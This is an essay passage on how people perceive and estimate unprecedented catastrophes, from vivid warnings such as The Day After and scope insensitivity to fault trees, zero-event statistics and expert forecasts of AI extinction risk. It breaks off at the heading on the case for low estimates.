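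An image may fail because it distracts people from the argument. In *Vividness Can Undermine or Enhance Message Processing*, Smith and Shaffer gave 45 students a text about the dangers of smoking, drinking and overeating. One version said that alcohol slows reactions and so causes "bloody, bone-crushing accidents". Another used an image unrelated to danger, saying that alcohol slows reactions "to a snail's pace". Students who read the first version later recalled 6.5 arguments on average, compared with 4.2 for both the second version and a plain one.

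Smith and Shaffer suggest that a poor match between image and argument also explains Frey and Eagly's result. One of the messages in that study argued that airlines should not publicise terrorist threats, and its vivid version called the terrorists "foaming martyrs". Readers who pictured such a person on their own flight would probably want to be warned. This explanation is plausible, but Blondé and Girandola found no sign across their experiments that matching the image to the argument made a difference.

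People may also overrate vivid messages. In two experiments by Rebecca Collins and colleagues (1988), participants thought a vivid message was more persuasive than a dull one, but it changed their attitudes no more. Campaigners who choose the message that feels powerful could make the same mistake.

### The Day After

The largest test of a vivid warning took place on November 20, 1983, when the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about how a nuclear attack on the United States affects people in and around Lawrence, Kansas. It was the most-watched television film up to that time, according to *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012). Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons organised viewing parties because they expected the film to win people over. Supporters of deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate, feared that it would, and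 one conservative publisher predicted "ignorant public hysteria". Counsellors set up telephone lines for distressed viewers, but few people called.

Psychologists ran dozens of studies around the broadcast. Fiske reviewed them in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986) and found that the film changed what people thought a nuclear war would be like. They became more pessimistic about shelter, food, medical care and their own chances of survival. They also thought about nuclear war more often, though this faded after several weeks. But more than a dozen studies looked for a change in views on nuclear policy and found none. In a 1970 study, a documentary about Hiroshima and Nagasaki similarly made viewers more anxious without changing their policy views.

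For *Before and after the day after* (1986), Crossen, Smith and colleagues surveyed Americans by telephone on the evening that *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, was broadcast. They interviewed some people before the film and others after it. Views on weapons and nuclear war did not shift, but support for President Ronald Reagan rose, although many had expected the film to damage his arms policy. Expectations of nuclear war did not surge either. Powell, in a master's thesis at the University of Chicago, notes that they had peaked in 1982 and were already falling when the film came out.

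Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) found larger effects in *Fallout From The Day After*, which surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. After the broadcast, people were more inclined to take part in anti-nuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film. They also felt less able to do anything useful about nuclear war, which conflicts with Fiske's conclusion that the film had essentially no effect on people's sense of their own political influence. The results are compatible with Fiske's account on policy, because Schofield and Pavelchak measured feelings, expectations and intentions rather than opinions about what the government should do. Many of the changes appeared in people who had not watched the film, which suggests that weeks of news coverage caused part of the effect.

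For several reasons, the film might have changed people's picture of a nuclear war without changing their politics. About 77% of Americans already supported a freeze if both sides took part, so that figure had limited room to rise. The film also left open how to prevent a war, which was what Americans disagreed about. Overpeck describes a news programme's interviews with two politically active families about the film. The Bartons, who wanted a freeze, saw it as a slap in the face for anyone complacent about nuclear weapons. The Levys, who supported deterrence, saw it as propaganda meant to make Americans disarm. Neither family could point to a particular part of the film it agreed or disagreed with.

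Americans already sensed the danger before the film. Fiske reports a Pittsburgh survey in which people put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetimes at about one in three, and most Americans expected to die if it came. Yet most rarely worried about it and did nothing. People who campaigned against nuclear weapons had more concrete and detailed images of nuclear war, but they also believed that citizens could help prevent it. Their images may have resulted from their activism, since they thought about the subject every day. If people need to believe that action can succeed before they act on their concern, a film that makes them feel helpless could weaken its own message.

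### What Reagan saw

Reagan watched *The Day After* at Camp David on October 10, 1983, almost six weeks before the public did. In *Diary Entry*, Reagan (1983) called it "very effective" and wrote that it had left him "greatly depressed". He concluded that the country had to do everything it could "to have a deterrent" and to prevent nuclear war. On November 18, two days before the broadcast, he described the film as "anti-nuke" propaganda. His Secretary of State was due to appear on ABC right after it, and the administration planned to present the film as showing "why we must keep on doing what we're doing".

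Craig (2023) gives the film a larger role, arguing in *The Day After* that the events of that autumn, including Reagan's viewing of the film, led to a "stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy". Overpeck finds no immediately noticeable effect on foreign policy. Reagan kept insisting that the United States station new missiles in Europe, and more than a year passed before it returned to arms negotiations with the Soviet Union.

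The film may have contributed to a slower change, but too much else happened that autumn to isolate its effect. The Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner in September, and in early November its military came close to mistaking a NATO exercise for a nuclear attack. Reagan's November 18 entry also records a briefing on US plans in the event of a nuclear attack, which he called "most sobering", and a conversation about opening channels to the Soviets, whom he thought "paranoid about being attacked". The diary is the better evidence of his first reaction because he wrote it before anyone knew how the Cold War would end. It shows that he felt the horror strongly and took it as support for the policy he already had.

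### A talk about AI at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) is a small study of whether a public event could change views on extinction from AI. The event took place at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. The Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, after which the audience asked questions. The study reports the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 people present gave before and after the event.

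Respondents chose one of seven ranges for how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies went on developing it largely without outside interference. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, a move of only one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The mean rose by only about 6 percentage points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

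Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, 9 gave a higher probability afterwards and none gave a lower one. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, none gave a higher probability and 2 gave a lower one. Newcomers may have been learning something that experts already knew, or they may have been less able to spot the weak points in a one-sided case. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

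The audience was also unusual. People who spend an evening at a talk with that title are probably more worried than most, and they started at a median of 50%, whereas AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this, and that people may have felt pressure to report more worry after hearing the speaker. The study had no comparison group. It also had no later survey, so nobody knows whether the change lasted. Soares was the speaker and Kestin the moderator, so they were studying the effect of their own event. Because Soares was presenting an argument, the study is evidence about persuasion in general more than about vivid images.

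### Why a detailed story is less likely to come true

People have to invent details to make an unprecedented disaster vivid, and each detail makes the story less likely to come true. Judging a detailed story more likely than a simpler version of it is called the conjunction fallacy. The forecasters who gave a story a higher probability when it included an invasion of Poland made this mistake.

Tversky and Kahneman reported that result in 1983, along with another about a natural disaster. They asked one group of students how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people within the year. They asked another group how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people. The first group's average estimate was 2.2% and the second's was 3.1%, even though the first question already included floods caused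 by a California earthquake. The earthquake gives the flood a cause, which makes it easier to believe.

The probability of a scenario falls quickly as uncertain steps are added. Suppose a catastrophe scenario requires five events in sequence, and each has an 80% chance if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all five is 0.8 to the power of 5, or about 33%. A reader who finds every step convincing may think the whole scenario is about 80% likely.

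People often judge a detailed description to be more likely than a broader one that includes it, but they make this mistake less often when asked about frequencies. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example, most people think Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. When Fiedler (1988) instead asked how many out of 100 women like Linda fit each label, the share of people who made the error fell from 91% to 22%. Some of the original error may therefore come from how people understand the word "probable" rather than from a belief that detail makes things likelier.

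The opposite error is to multiply the probabilities of the steps in one story and conclude that the danger is small. A disaster can usually happen in more than one way. If three independent routes to the same catastrophe each had a 33% chance, the chance of at least one occurring would be about 70%. A sceptic who shows that one AI scenario is improbable has therefore not shown that the overall danger is small. But whoever wrote the scenario still has to explain why it represents a larger class of dangers, because its details can't count as evidence.

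### Birds in oil ponds

Giving people numbers instead of potentially misleading images may not make their concern match the scale of a catastrophe. People often show scope insensitivity, which means that their concern grows far less than the number of people (or animals) harmed.

In the standard example, William Desvousges and colleagues (1993) asked shoppers how much their households would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. Some read that the measure would save 2,000 birds a year, some 20,000 and some 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so a hundredfold increase in the number of birds raised the amount by a tenth.

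Kahneman and colleagues later suggested that people picture one exhausted bird, its feathers soaked in oil, and offer an amount of money that expresses how the picture makes them feel. On this account, the number of birds doesn't affect the offer, because the picture is the same for 2,000 birds as for 200,000. If an image can cause scope insensitivity in this way, adding a vivid picture to a statistic may not help people understand the statistic.

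The study has weaknesses. Each shopper saw only one number and had nothing to compare it with, and few people know whether 20,000 is a lot of birds. The survey also described the three numbers as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population, all of which sound small. The oil company Exxon paid for the research while it faced claims over the Exxon Valdez spill, so it had an interest in showing that surveys of this kind were unreliable. The economist Richard Carson (1997) collected many other surveys in which people did offer more money for a larger benefit, though often not proportionally more.

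### Ten times as many lives

David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues (1997) found a similar pattern with human lives. They asked people to imagine running a foundation and to state the fewest lives a medical research institute would have to save each year to deserve a $10 million grant. When the disease the institute studied killed 15,000 people a year, the median answer was 9,000. When it killed 290,000, the median was 100,000. People required the institute to save more than ten times as many lives for the same grant because the disease killed more people.

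The second answer would also have been 9,000 if respondents had cared only about the number of lives saved, and 174,000 (60% of 290,000) if they had cared only about the share of victims saved. The actual answer was between the two. A funder may also raise the standard for a common disease because they expect $10 million to go further against it, without thinking that each life is worth less.

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues called the effect psychophysical numbing, by analogy with the senses. Lighting one candle makes an obvious difference in a dark room and hardly any in a bright one. Paul Slovic, one of the researchers, drew this as a curve in a 2007 paper. Concern rises steeply with the first few deaths and then flattens, so each further death adds less. A simple formula for such a curve is

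concern = N^b

where N is the number of deaths and b is a number between 0 and 1. If b were 1, every death would count equally. If b is 0.25, multiplying the deaths by 10,000 multiplies concern by only 10. One death then produces 1 unit of concern, 10,000 deaths produce 10 units, and 100 million produce 100. The death of all 8 billion people alive produces about 300, only three times as much as the death of 100 million.

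The formula can also describe the answers about medical research. The value of saving lives is the concern about the deaths expected without the research minus the concern about the deaths that still happen with it. With b at 0.25, saving 9,000 people out of 15,000 is worth 15,000^0.25 − 6,000^0.25, or 2.27 units. Saving 100,000 out of 290,000 is worth 2.33, which is almost the same. This doesn't confirm the curve, because it was easy to find a value of b that fits only two answers. The same value fails for the birds, because it implies that people would pay about three times as much for 200,000 as for 2,000. In general, no single value of b describes how people respond to numbers.

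A flattening curve shows that people respond too similarly to disasters of different sizes. It doesn't prove that they care too little about large ones, since someone could have the right level of concern for a million deaths and react far too strongly to ten. This can still do harm when a decision-maker has a fixed budget, because the worst disasters will get less than their share of the money.

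### One child or millions

Slovic also suggested that concern peaks at a single victim and falls as the number grows. The best-known support comes from research on identifiable victims, which finds that people give more help to one named person than to victims described by statistics. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) paid participants $5 and invited them to donate some of it to relieve hunger in Africa. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average. People who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. Those who received both gave $1.43, so adding the statistics seemed to reduce donations to Rokia.

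Later studies have given this finding little support. When Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated the experiment with about 1,000 people, those who read about an identified victim did not give more. Majumder and colleagues failed to reproduce a 2005 experiment by Kogut and Ritov, in which people offered more to treat one identified sick child than to treat a group of eight. Lee and Feeley (2016) pooled 41 studies and found that identifying the victim had a very small average effect (a correlation of 0.05).

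Failed repetitions of the single-victim experiments weaken the claim that concern falls as victims are added. They weaken the claim that concern rises too slowly much less, because other evidence supports it. The evidence now suggests that it usually makes little difference whether charities and campaigners show one victim's face or cite statistics, though they are often told that the face will achieve more.

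### Extinction and near-extinction

If people have trouble telling large disasters apart, they might also miss how extinction differs from the others. In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the second and third was much greater than between the first and second, because only extinction would prevent all future generations from existing.

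Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber (2019) asked members of the public a question similar to Parfit's, but with a catastrophe that kills 80% of people instead of 99%. Most people thought that extinction was the worst outcome and that humanity should prevent it. But in the basic version of the question, most saw a bigger difference between no catastrophe and 80% dead than between 80% and 100% dead. Only about 23% shared Parfit's view that the second difference was greater.

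Diminishing concern would produce that answer, but so would counting deaths. In a world of 8 billion, the first step kills 6.4 billion people and the second kills another 1.6 billion, so anyone who counts only people now alive should think the first is worse. To agree with Parfit, a person also has to care about future lives. Philosophers disagree about how much those lives matter, so the majority's answer is not a mistake in the way the conjunction fallacy is.

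Other versions of the question suggest attention also plays a part. When Schubert and colleagues asked about zebras instead of humans, about 44% thought extinction was uniquely bad. When the catastrophe made people infertile but killed nobody, about 47% did. Billions of deaths seem to draw attention away from the future, so more people consider it when the scenario leaves those deaths out. Even then, about half did not agree with Parfit.

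The figure rose to about 77% when the researchers told people that humanity would otherwise go on to have a very long and very good future. This version drew attention to the future and also removed any doubt about how good it would be. Someone with that doubt could imagine extinction clearly, count the dead correctly and still think most of the harm lies in the first 80% of deaths.

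## Can experts calculate a risk that has never materialised?

They can, but the result depends on whether they have thought of every way the disaster could happen and understood each one correctly. Experts can sometimes show that a danger is negligible when well-tested physics governs it. They have much less evidence when the danger depends on how people and new machines will behave. In a 2022 tournament, specialists and skilled forecasters spent months estimating risks such as human extinction from AI, and the two groups' typical estimates of that risk still differed about eightfold.

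### How a fault tree works

Engineers can estimate the probability of a reactor meltdown without a history of meltdowns by breaking the accident down into smaller failures that have happened many times, such as a pump stopping or a valve sticking, and using the records of those. Their usual tool is the fault tree, a diagram that starts from the disaster and branches down into the ways it could happen. They multiply the probabilities of failures that must happen together, and add the probabilities of failures when any one of them would be enough. Adding is accurate enough as long as the probabilities are small.

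Suppose a reactor overheats if its main pump fails and its backup pump then fails to start. The main pump has a 1% chance of failing each year, and the backup has a 1% chance of not starting when needed. The chance of both is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000 a year. If an earthquake strong enough to wreck both pumps has a chance of 2 in 10,000 a year, the true risk is about 3 in 10,000. An analyst who forgets earthquakes will report about a third of the true risk, even if the arithmetic is correct.

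A fault tree can look more objective than it is because it contains numbers. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) points out that somebody has to decide which branches to draw and how much each one matters. It reproduces a tree for nuclear waste buried in a salt deposit, with branches for meteorites, volcanoes, accidental drilling and a badly sealed mine shaft, among others. The analysts could not use records of past accidents to check whether that list was complete.

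Multiplying probabilities is especially risky when the parts can fail for the same reason. The Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama had five emergency cooling systems, but their electrical cables ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five. If each system had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of losing all five would be 1 in 10 billion. One fire in the wrong place is so much more likely than that that it accounts for almost all of the risk.

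The American government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 used these methods to estimate the chance that a reactor core would melt. Three years later, a review committee praised the study's advances but was "certain that the error bands are understated", though it could not say by how much. The arithmetic can also go wrong. *Can We Trust PSA?* compares methods of turning these diagrams into numbers and finds that the nuclear industry's standard shortcut gives wrong results in a significant proportion of cases.

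### Missing branches

Analysts could correct for an incomplete list if they could judge well how much it left out. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people can do this. They showed students a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. The full version had six main branches, such as the battery, the fuel system and mischief, plus a seventh for all other problems. The students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

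Other students saw a version with three of the six branches removed. Failures that belonged to the missing branches should have ended up under "all other problems", but most did not. The researchers then repeated the test with professional mechanics who had about 15 years of experience. Slovic and his colleagues give the shares that each group assigned to "all other problems":

| Group and missing branches | Share with the full diagram | Share expected after the cut | Share people gave |
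|---|---|---|---|
| Students; starting system, ignition and mischief missing | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students; battery, fuel and engine missing | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics; starting system, ignition and mischief missing | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start. This effect matters more for catastrophes, because decision-makers usually want to know the total risk.

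Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as everyone else, which seems too harsh. When the same three branches were missing, the mechanics moved about 40% of the missing share to "all other problems", while the students moved only about 16%. Experience seems to have helped, although only 29 mechanics took part. But mechanics see cars every week that won't start, and nobody has comparable experience with an unprecedented catastrophe.

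People may also have trusted the diagram because they reasonably assumed that a researcher's list of causes would include the main ones. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested this explanation against two others, that people were unsure which branch a given cause belonged to and that causes missing from the page did not come to mind. Their results pointed mainly to missing causes not coming to mind, with uncertainty about the branches adding to the problem.

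The experiment compared people's answers with one another, not with repair records, so it doesn't show that the full diagram produced accurate estimates. Other research has found that people tend to give an event a higher total probability when it is broken into more parts. A longer list can therefore lead people to overestimate a risk, just as a short one can lead them to underestimate it.

Omissions matter most when a disaster has many possible causes, each fairly unlikely. If ten independent causes each have a 3% chance of producing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97^10, or 26%. An analyst who estimates four of these chances correctly but overlooks the other six causes would put the total at 11%.

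The routes may also not be independent. If the same conditions make several of them likely, they will tend to occur together, and the chance of at least one will be below 26%. An analyst who ignores shared causes will overestimate the risk when any one failure is enough for disaster, but underestimate it when several safeguards all have to fail.

### What a clean record proves

Experts can also estimate a risk from the historical record, without listing its causes. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years without a full-scale nuclear war. If the chance of such a war were p each year, the chance of n years without one would be (1 − p)^n. Statisticians often set an upper limit on p at the value that would give those n years a 5% chance of passing without a war. That limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

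Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended that surgeons use the "rule of three", which divides three by the number of trials without an event to get an upper limit on its risk. A surgeon who has performed 300 operations without a certain complication can be fairly confident only that the risk is below 1% per operation. For 80 years without a nuclear war, the limit is 3/80, or nearly 4% a year. At that rate, the chance of a nuclear war in the next 80 years would be 95%. People would also expect to see 80 years without a nuclear war if the risk were one in a million a year.

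A shorter record without accidents is weaker evidence that the risk is low. The space shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before the Challenger disaster. That record could not rule out a risk of almost 12% per flight, let alone support the estimate of 1 in 100,000 that some managers quoted.

Four per cent is an upper limit, though, and quoting it as an estimate exaggerates the risk. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that "it is better to be candid than conservative" and recommends that analysts combine the record with everything else they know. The result depends heavily on their starting assumption. Someone who begins by treating every possible yearly risk as equally likely will estimate the risk at 1.2% after 80 years without an event. Another starting assumption that statisticians also regard as neutral gives 0.6%. Someone whose other evidence points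 to 1 in 1,000, and carries about as much weight as a thousand years of observation, will arrive at 1 in 1,080. The record hardly affects that last estimate, so nearly all of the debate about it has to concern the other evidence.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining such limits compounds their pessimism. An analyst who enters the limit on every branch of a fault tree assumes that all the risks are near their highest plausible values at once, which is far less likely than any one of them being that high.

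The rule also assumes that the risk stays the same from year to year. More countries have nuclear weapons now than in 1950, and the methods of controlling them have changed, so the 80 years cannot be treated as 80 trials of the same risk. This problem is worse for AI developers, because each new system replaces the ones that have run without a catastrophe.

### Records that only survivors can keep

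Nobody would be left to record human extinction, so every society that looks back will find that it has survived, however large the risk was. Concluding from this that the risk was small is a form of survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions from a sample that excludes the failures.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes how this problem affected the safety assessment of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a machine in New York State that smashes atomic nuclei together. Some people feared that the collider could create a clump of exotic "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into strange matter. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the visible stars. One influential analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

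The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005 that the Earth's survival was not enough to support this argument. Even if such disasters destroyed most planets, everyone able to study the question would live on one that had survived. They repaired the argument using the Earth's age. If planets were often destroyed, most observers should find themselves on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. They concluded that the risk was below 1 in a trillion a year. The original conclusion was right, but the expert reviewers had missed a flaw in the argument for it.

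An estimate of extinction risk can depend on whether humanity's survival so far counts as evidence. Suppose someone thinks the yearly risk of extinction is equally likely to be zero or 5%. At 5% a year, humanity would have less than a 2% chance of lasting 80 years. If surviving those 80 years counts as evidence, the probability that the risk is 5% falls from 50% to 1.6%; otherwise it stays at 50%.

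Critics of the survivorship argument think that survival does count as evidence about risk. The philosopher John Leslie imagined fifty expert marksmen shooting at a prisoner and all missing. The prisoner could not have observed a different outcome, because he would be dead, but he still has an excellent reason to suspect that they meant to miss. By the same reasoning, people who survive for a long time have reason to think that the danger was small.

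Defenders can answer that the prisoner was singled out before anyone fired, but the Earth was not. Even if the risk were high, some planets among a very large number would survive, and their inhabitants would have the same evidence as people on Earth. This answer is somewhat convincing for dangers as old as the planet. It is less convincing for nuclear weapons, because humanity already existed in 1945 and was in much the same position as the prisoner.

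Survivorship bias also matters much less for catastrophes short of extinction. A nuclear war that killed a fifth of humanity would leave billions of people who remembered it. The absence of such a war is therefore ordinary evidence about how likely one is, limited mainly by how short the record is.

### When the calculation itself is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg drew a broader lesson from the collider. When a safety report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, that is the chance if the report's argument is sound. The argument may contain a mistake, and its own figure cannot include that possibility. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

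P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. Suppose the report gives one in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and if it does, the disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The first part of the sum is about one in a billion. The second is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is therefore about one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report.

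A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Studies of hospital drug charts suggest that staff get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though a patient's life may depend on it. The strange-matter analysis had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of a flaw somewhere in the argument would be 0.3%, far more than a risk of 2 in a billion.

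A risk estimate can be wrong because of a mistake in the calculation, the model or the underlying theory. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. A model can leave out something important even when scientists know the relevant theory, and sometimes the theory itself is incomplete. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. He could not have included the heat from radioactive decay, because nobody had discovered radioactivity.

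Extremely small probabilities are therefore hard to take literally. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who co-wrote a safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, spoke of probabilities below 10^-40 that the collider would create a dangerous black hole. The physics may well imply such a number, but any human argument is far more likely than that to contain an error.

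Extra uncertainty could as easily lower a moderate risk estimate as raise it, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall and a great deal of room to rise. For the same reason, uncertainty tends to lower extremely high estimates. If an argument puts the chance of extinction at 95%, but has a 30% chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 5% if it were, the overall chance is 68%.

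Another objection is that the method would forbid almost everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and his colleagues reply that nobody knows how dropping a pencil could do that, so holding it seems just as likely to cause the disaster, and the two possibilities cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses a related worry called Pascal's mugging, in which somebody can demand any sacrifice by claiming a tiny chance of a large enough harm. It argues that this worry hardly applies to AI, because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

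The weak point in the method is P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, which Ord and his colleagues admit is the hardest number to estimate. In their example, replacing 1 in 1,000 with one in a billion brings the total back to about one in a billion, so the thousandfold increase depends on a guess. For the LHC, they argue that putting this number below 0.15% without a good reason would be too bold. But a mistake in a proof of safety doesn't make destruction likely, since engineers have built many machines without such a proof and none has destroyed the Earth.

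Additional independent arguments can make a risk estimate more reliable. The Large Hadron Collider's analysts argued that any black holes it produced should evaporate almost at once. They also argued that if such black holes were stable, those produced by cosmic rays should already have consumed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. A decision-maker who receives a tiny risk estimate can therefore learn more by asking how many independent arguments support it than by asking for a more precise figure.

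### Two calculations about bombs

Nuclear weapons physicists have made both a correct and an incorrect calculation of this kind. The correct one answered a question that the physicist Edward Teller raised in 1942, which was whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. The bomb might heat the air so much that nitrogen nuclei fused and released energy. If the burning air gained energy faster than it lost it, the reaction would spread around the world. Hans Bethe and other physicists calculated that the air would lose energy faster than it gained it. The project went ahead, and its scientists accepted any remaining risk on behalf of everyone else.

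Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument fully in a 1946 report. They assumed that nitrogen reacts much more readily than they thought it did, and found that the air would still lose more energy than it gained at every temperature. At the narrowest point, the loss was about 1.6 times the gain, at temperatures far above those a bomb of the time could produce over a large volume of air. They also acknowledged that the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and that more work was highly desirable.

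Eight years later, designers at the Los Alamos laboratory predicted that a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo would release the energy of 4 to 8 megatons of TNT. On March 1, 1954, it released 15 megatons. Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. Ord and his colleagues explain that the designers understood the relevant theory but left out of their model the contribution of lithium-7, a form of lithium that turned out to supply most of the energy.

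Both calculations came from leading physicists who knew the stakes were high, but they differed mainly in their purpose. The physicists studying atmospheric ignition only had to show that energy losses exceeded gains, so they could deliberately exaggerate the danger and check that the conclusion still held. The Castle Bravo designers needed an accurate total yield, and one missing reaction, like a missing branch in a fault tree, could ruin their estimate. Assuming the worst protects against many errors of this sort, but not against a process that nobody has thought of.

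This comparison favours the atmospheric calculation in one respect, because nobody would be alive to make it if that calculation had been wrong. Better evidence for the calculation comes from later measurements of how readily nitrogen nuclei react with one another, which supported the conclusion that the air would not burn.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Nobody can yet do a calculation like this for AI, because no accepted theory predicts how a much more capable system would behave. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that in such cases analysts must use rough expert judgements, since doing nothing is also a choice. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve prediction, collected such judgements from June to October 2022 in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were either specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, or "superforecasters",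 people with an excellent record of predicting events over the next few months or years.

*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage tournament in which participants first made forecasts alone and then discussed them in groups. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that helped others forecast better, but in 2022 they could not pay anyone for the accuracy of a forecast about 2100.

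The median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. For a catastrophe that would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, they were 20% and 9%.

*The Extinction Tournament*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that the specialists and superforecasters were supposed to converge by combining the specialists' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill. But on most of the risks, each group mostly kept its own view after months of reading the other's arguments. This suggests that they disagreed about something deeper than the facts, such as how far to trust a theoretical argument about unprecedented events.

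By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known, so the Forecasting Research Institute could check whether the superforecasters or the specialists deserved more trust. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both underestimated AI progress. On average, the superforecasters gave a 9.7% probability to the progress that occurred on four AI benchmarks, and the specialists gave it 24.6%. AI systems also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%.

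The specialists' more accurate forecasts about AI don't show that they are also right about extinction. They had also predicted faster change than the superforecasters in climate technology, where both groups overestimated progress and the specialists were less accurate. The specialists had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters had expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

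The institute also found almost no link between how accurately participants predicted the next three years and how worried they were about long-term risk. Short-term accuracy therefore gives a decision-maker little help in choosing between the estimates of 3% and 0.38%.

### The 2026 Delphi study

A more recent survey gives much higher numbers, partly because it asked a different question. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 AI risk specialists from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own answers. In this study, 214 people completed all three rounds.

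Specialists in each of 24 kinds of risk divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. If organisations and governments added no new safeguards, the average estimate for a catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. With practical and affordable safeguards, both estimates fell to about 12%, but none of the 24 fell below 5%.

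"Catastrophic" here covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would count. The 2022 tournament set its threshold at about 800 million deaths, so its estimates for 2030 were unsurprisingly far lower, between 0.01% and 0.35%.

The 18 figures also can't be combined as if they were independent. Eighteen independent risks of 10% would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030, but Saeri and colleagues warn against drawing that conclusion. They did not ask for an overall probability, and one event could fall into several categories.

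The answer form may have raised the estimates. The psychologists Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed in 2005 that when people divide probability among listed options, they tend to give shares that are too close to equal. An unsure specialist who spread her points evenly over the five levels of harm would give "catastrophic" 20%, close to the highest averages in the study. The specialists may have given this outcome too much probability because it was listed, just as people in the car experiment gave too little to causes that were not. The study cannot show how large this effect was, but it was probably not the only influence, because the averages differed between risks and fell when the specialists imagined better safeguards.

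The specialists surveyed may also be unrepresentative. Many volunteered or were recommended by colleagues, and people who worry about AI are more likely to study its risks and to answer a survey about them. Saeri and his colleagues acknowledge this, and describe the percentages as a summary of beliefs that nobody has checked against real frequencies. The study is more useful for ranking the risks than for setting an insurance premium.

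### The case for low estimates

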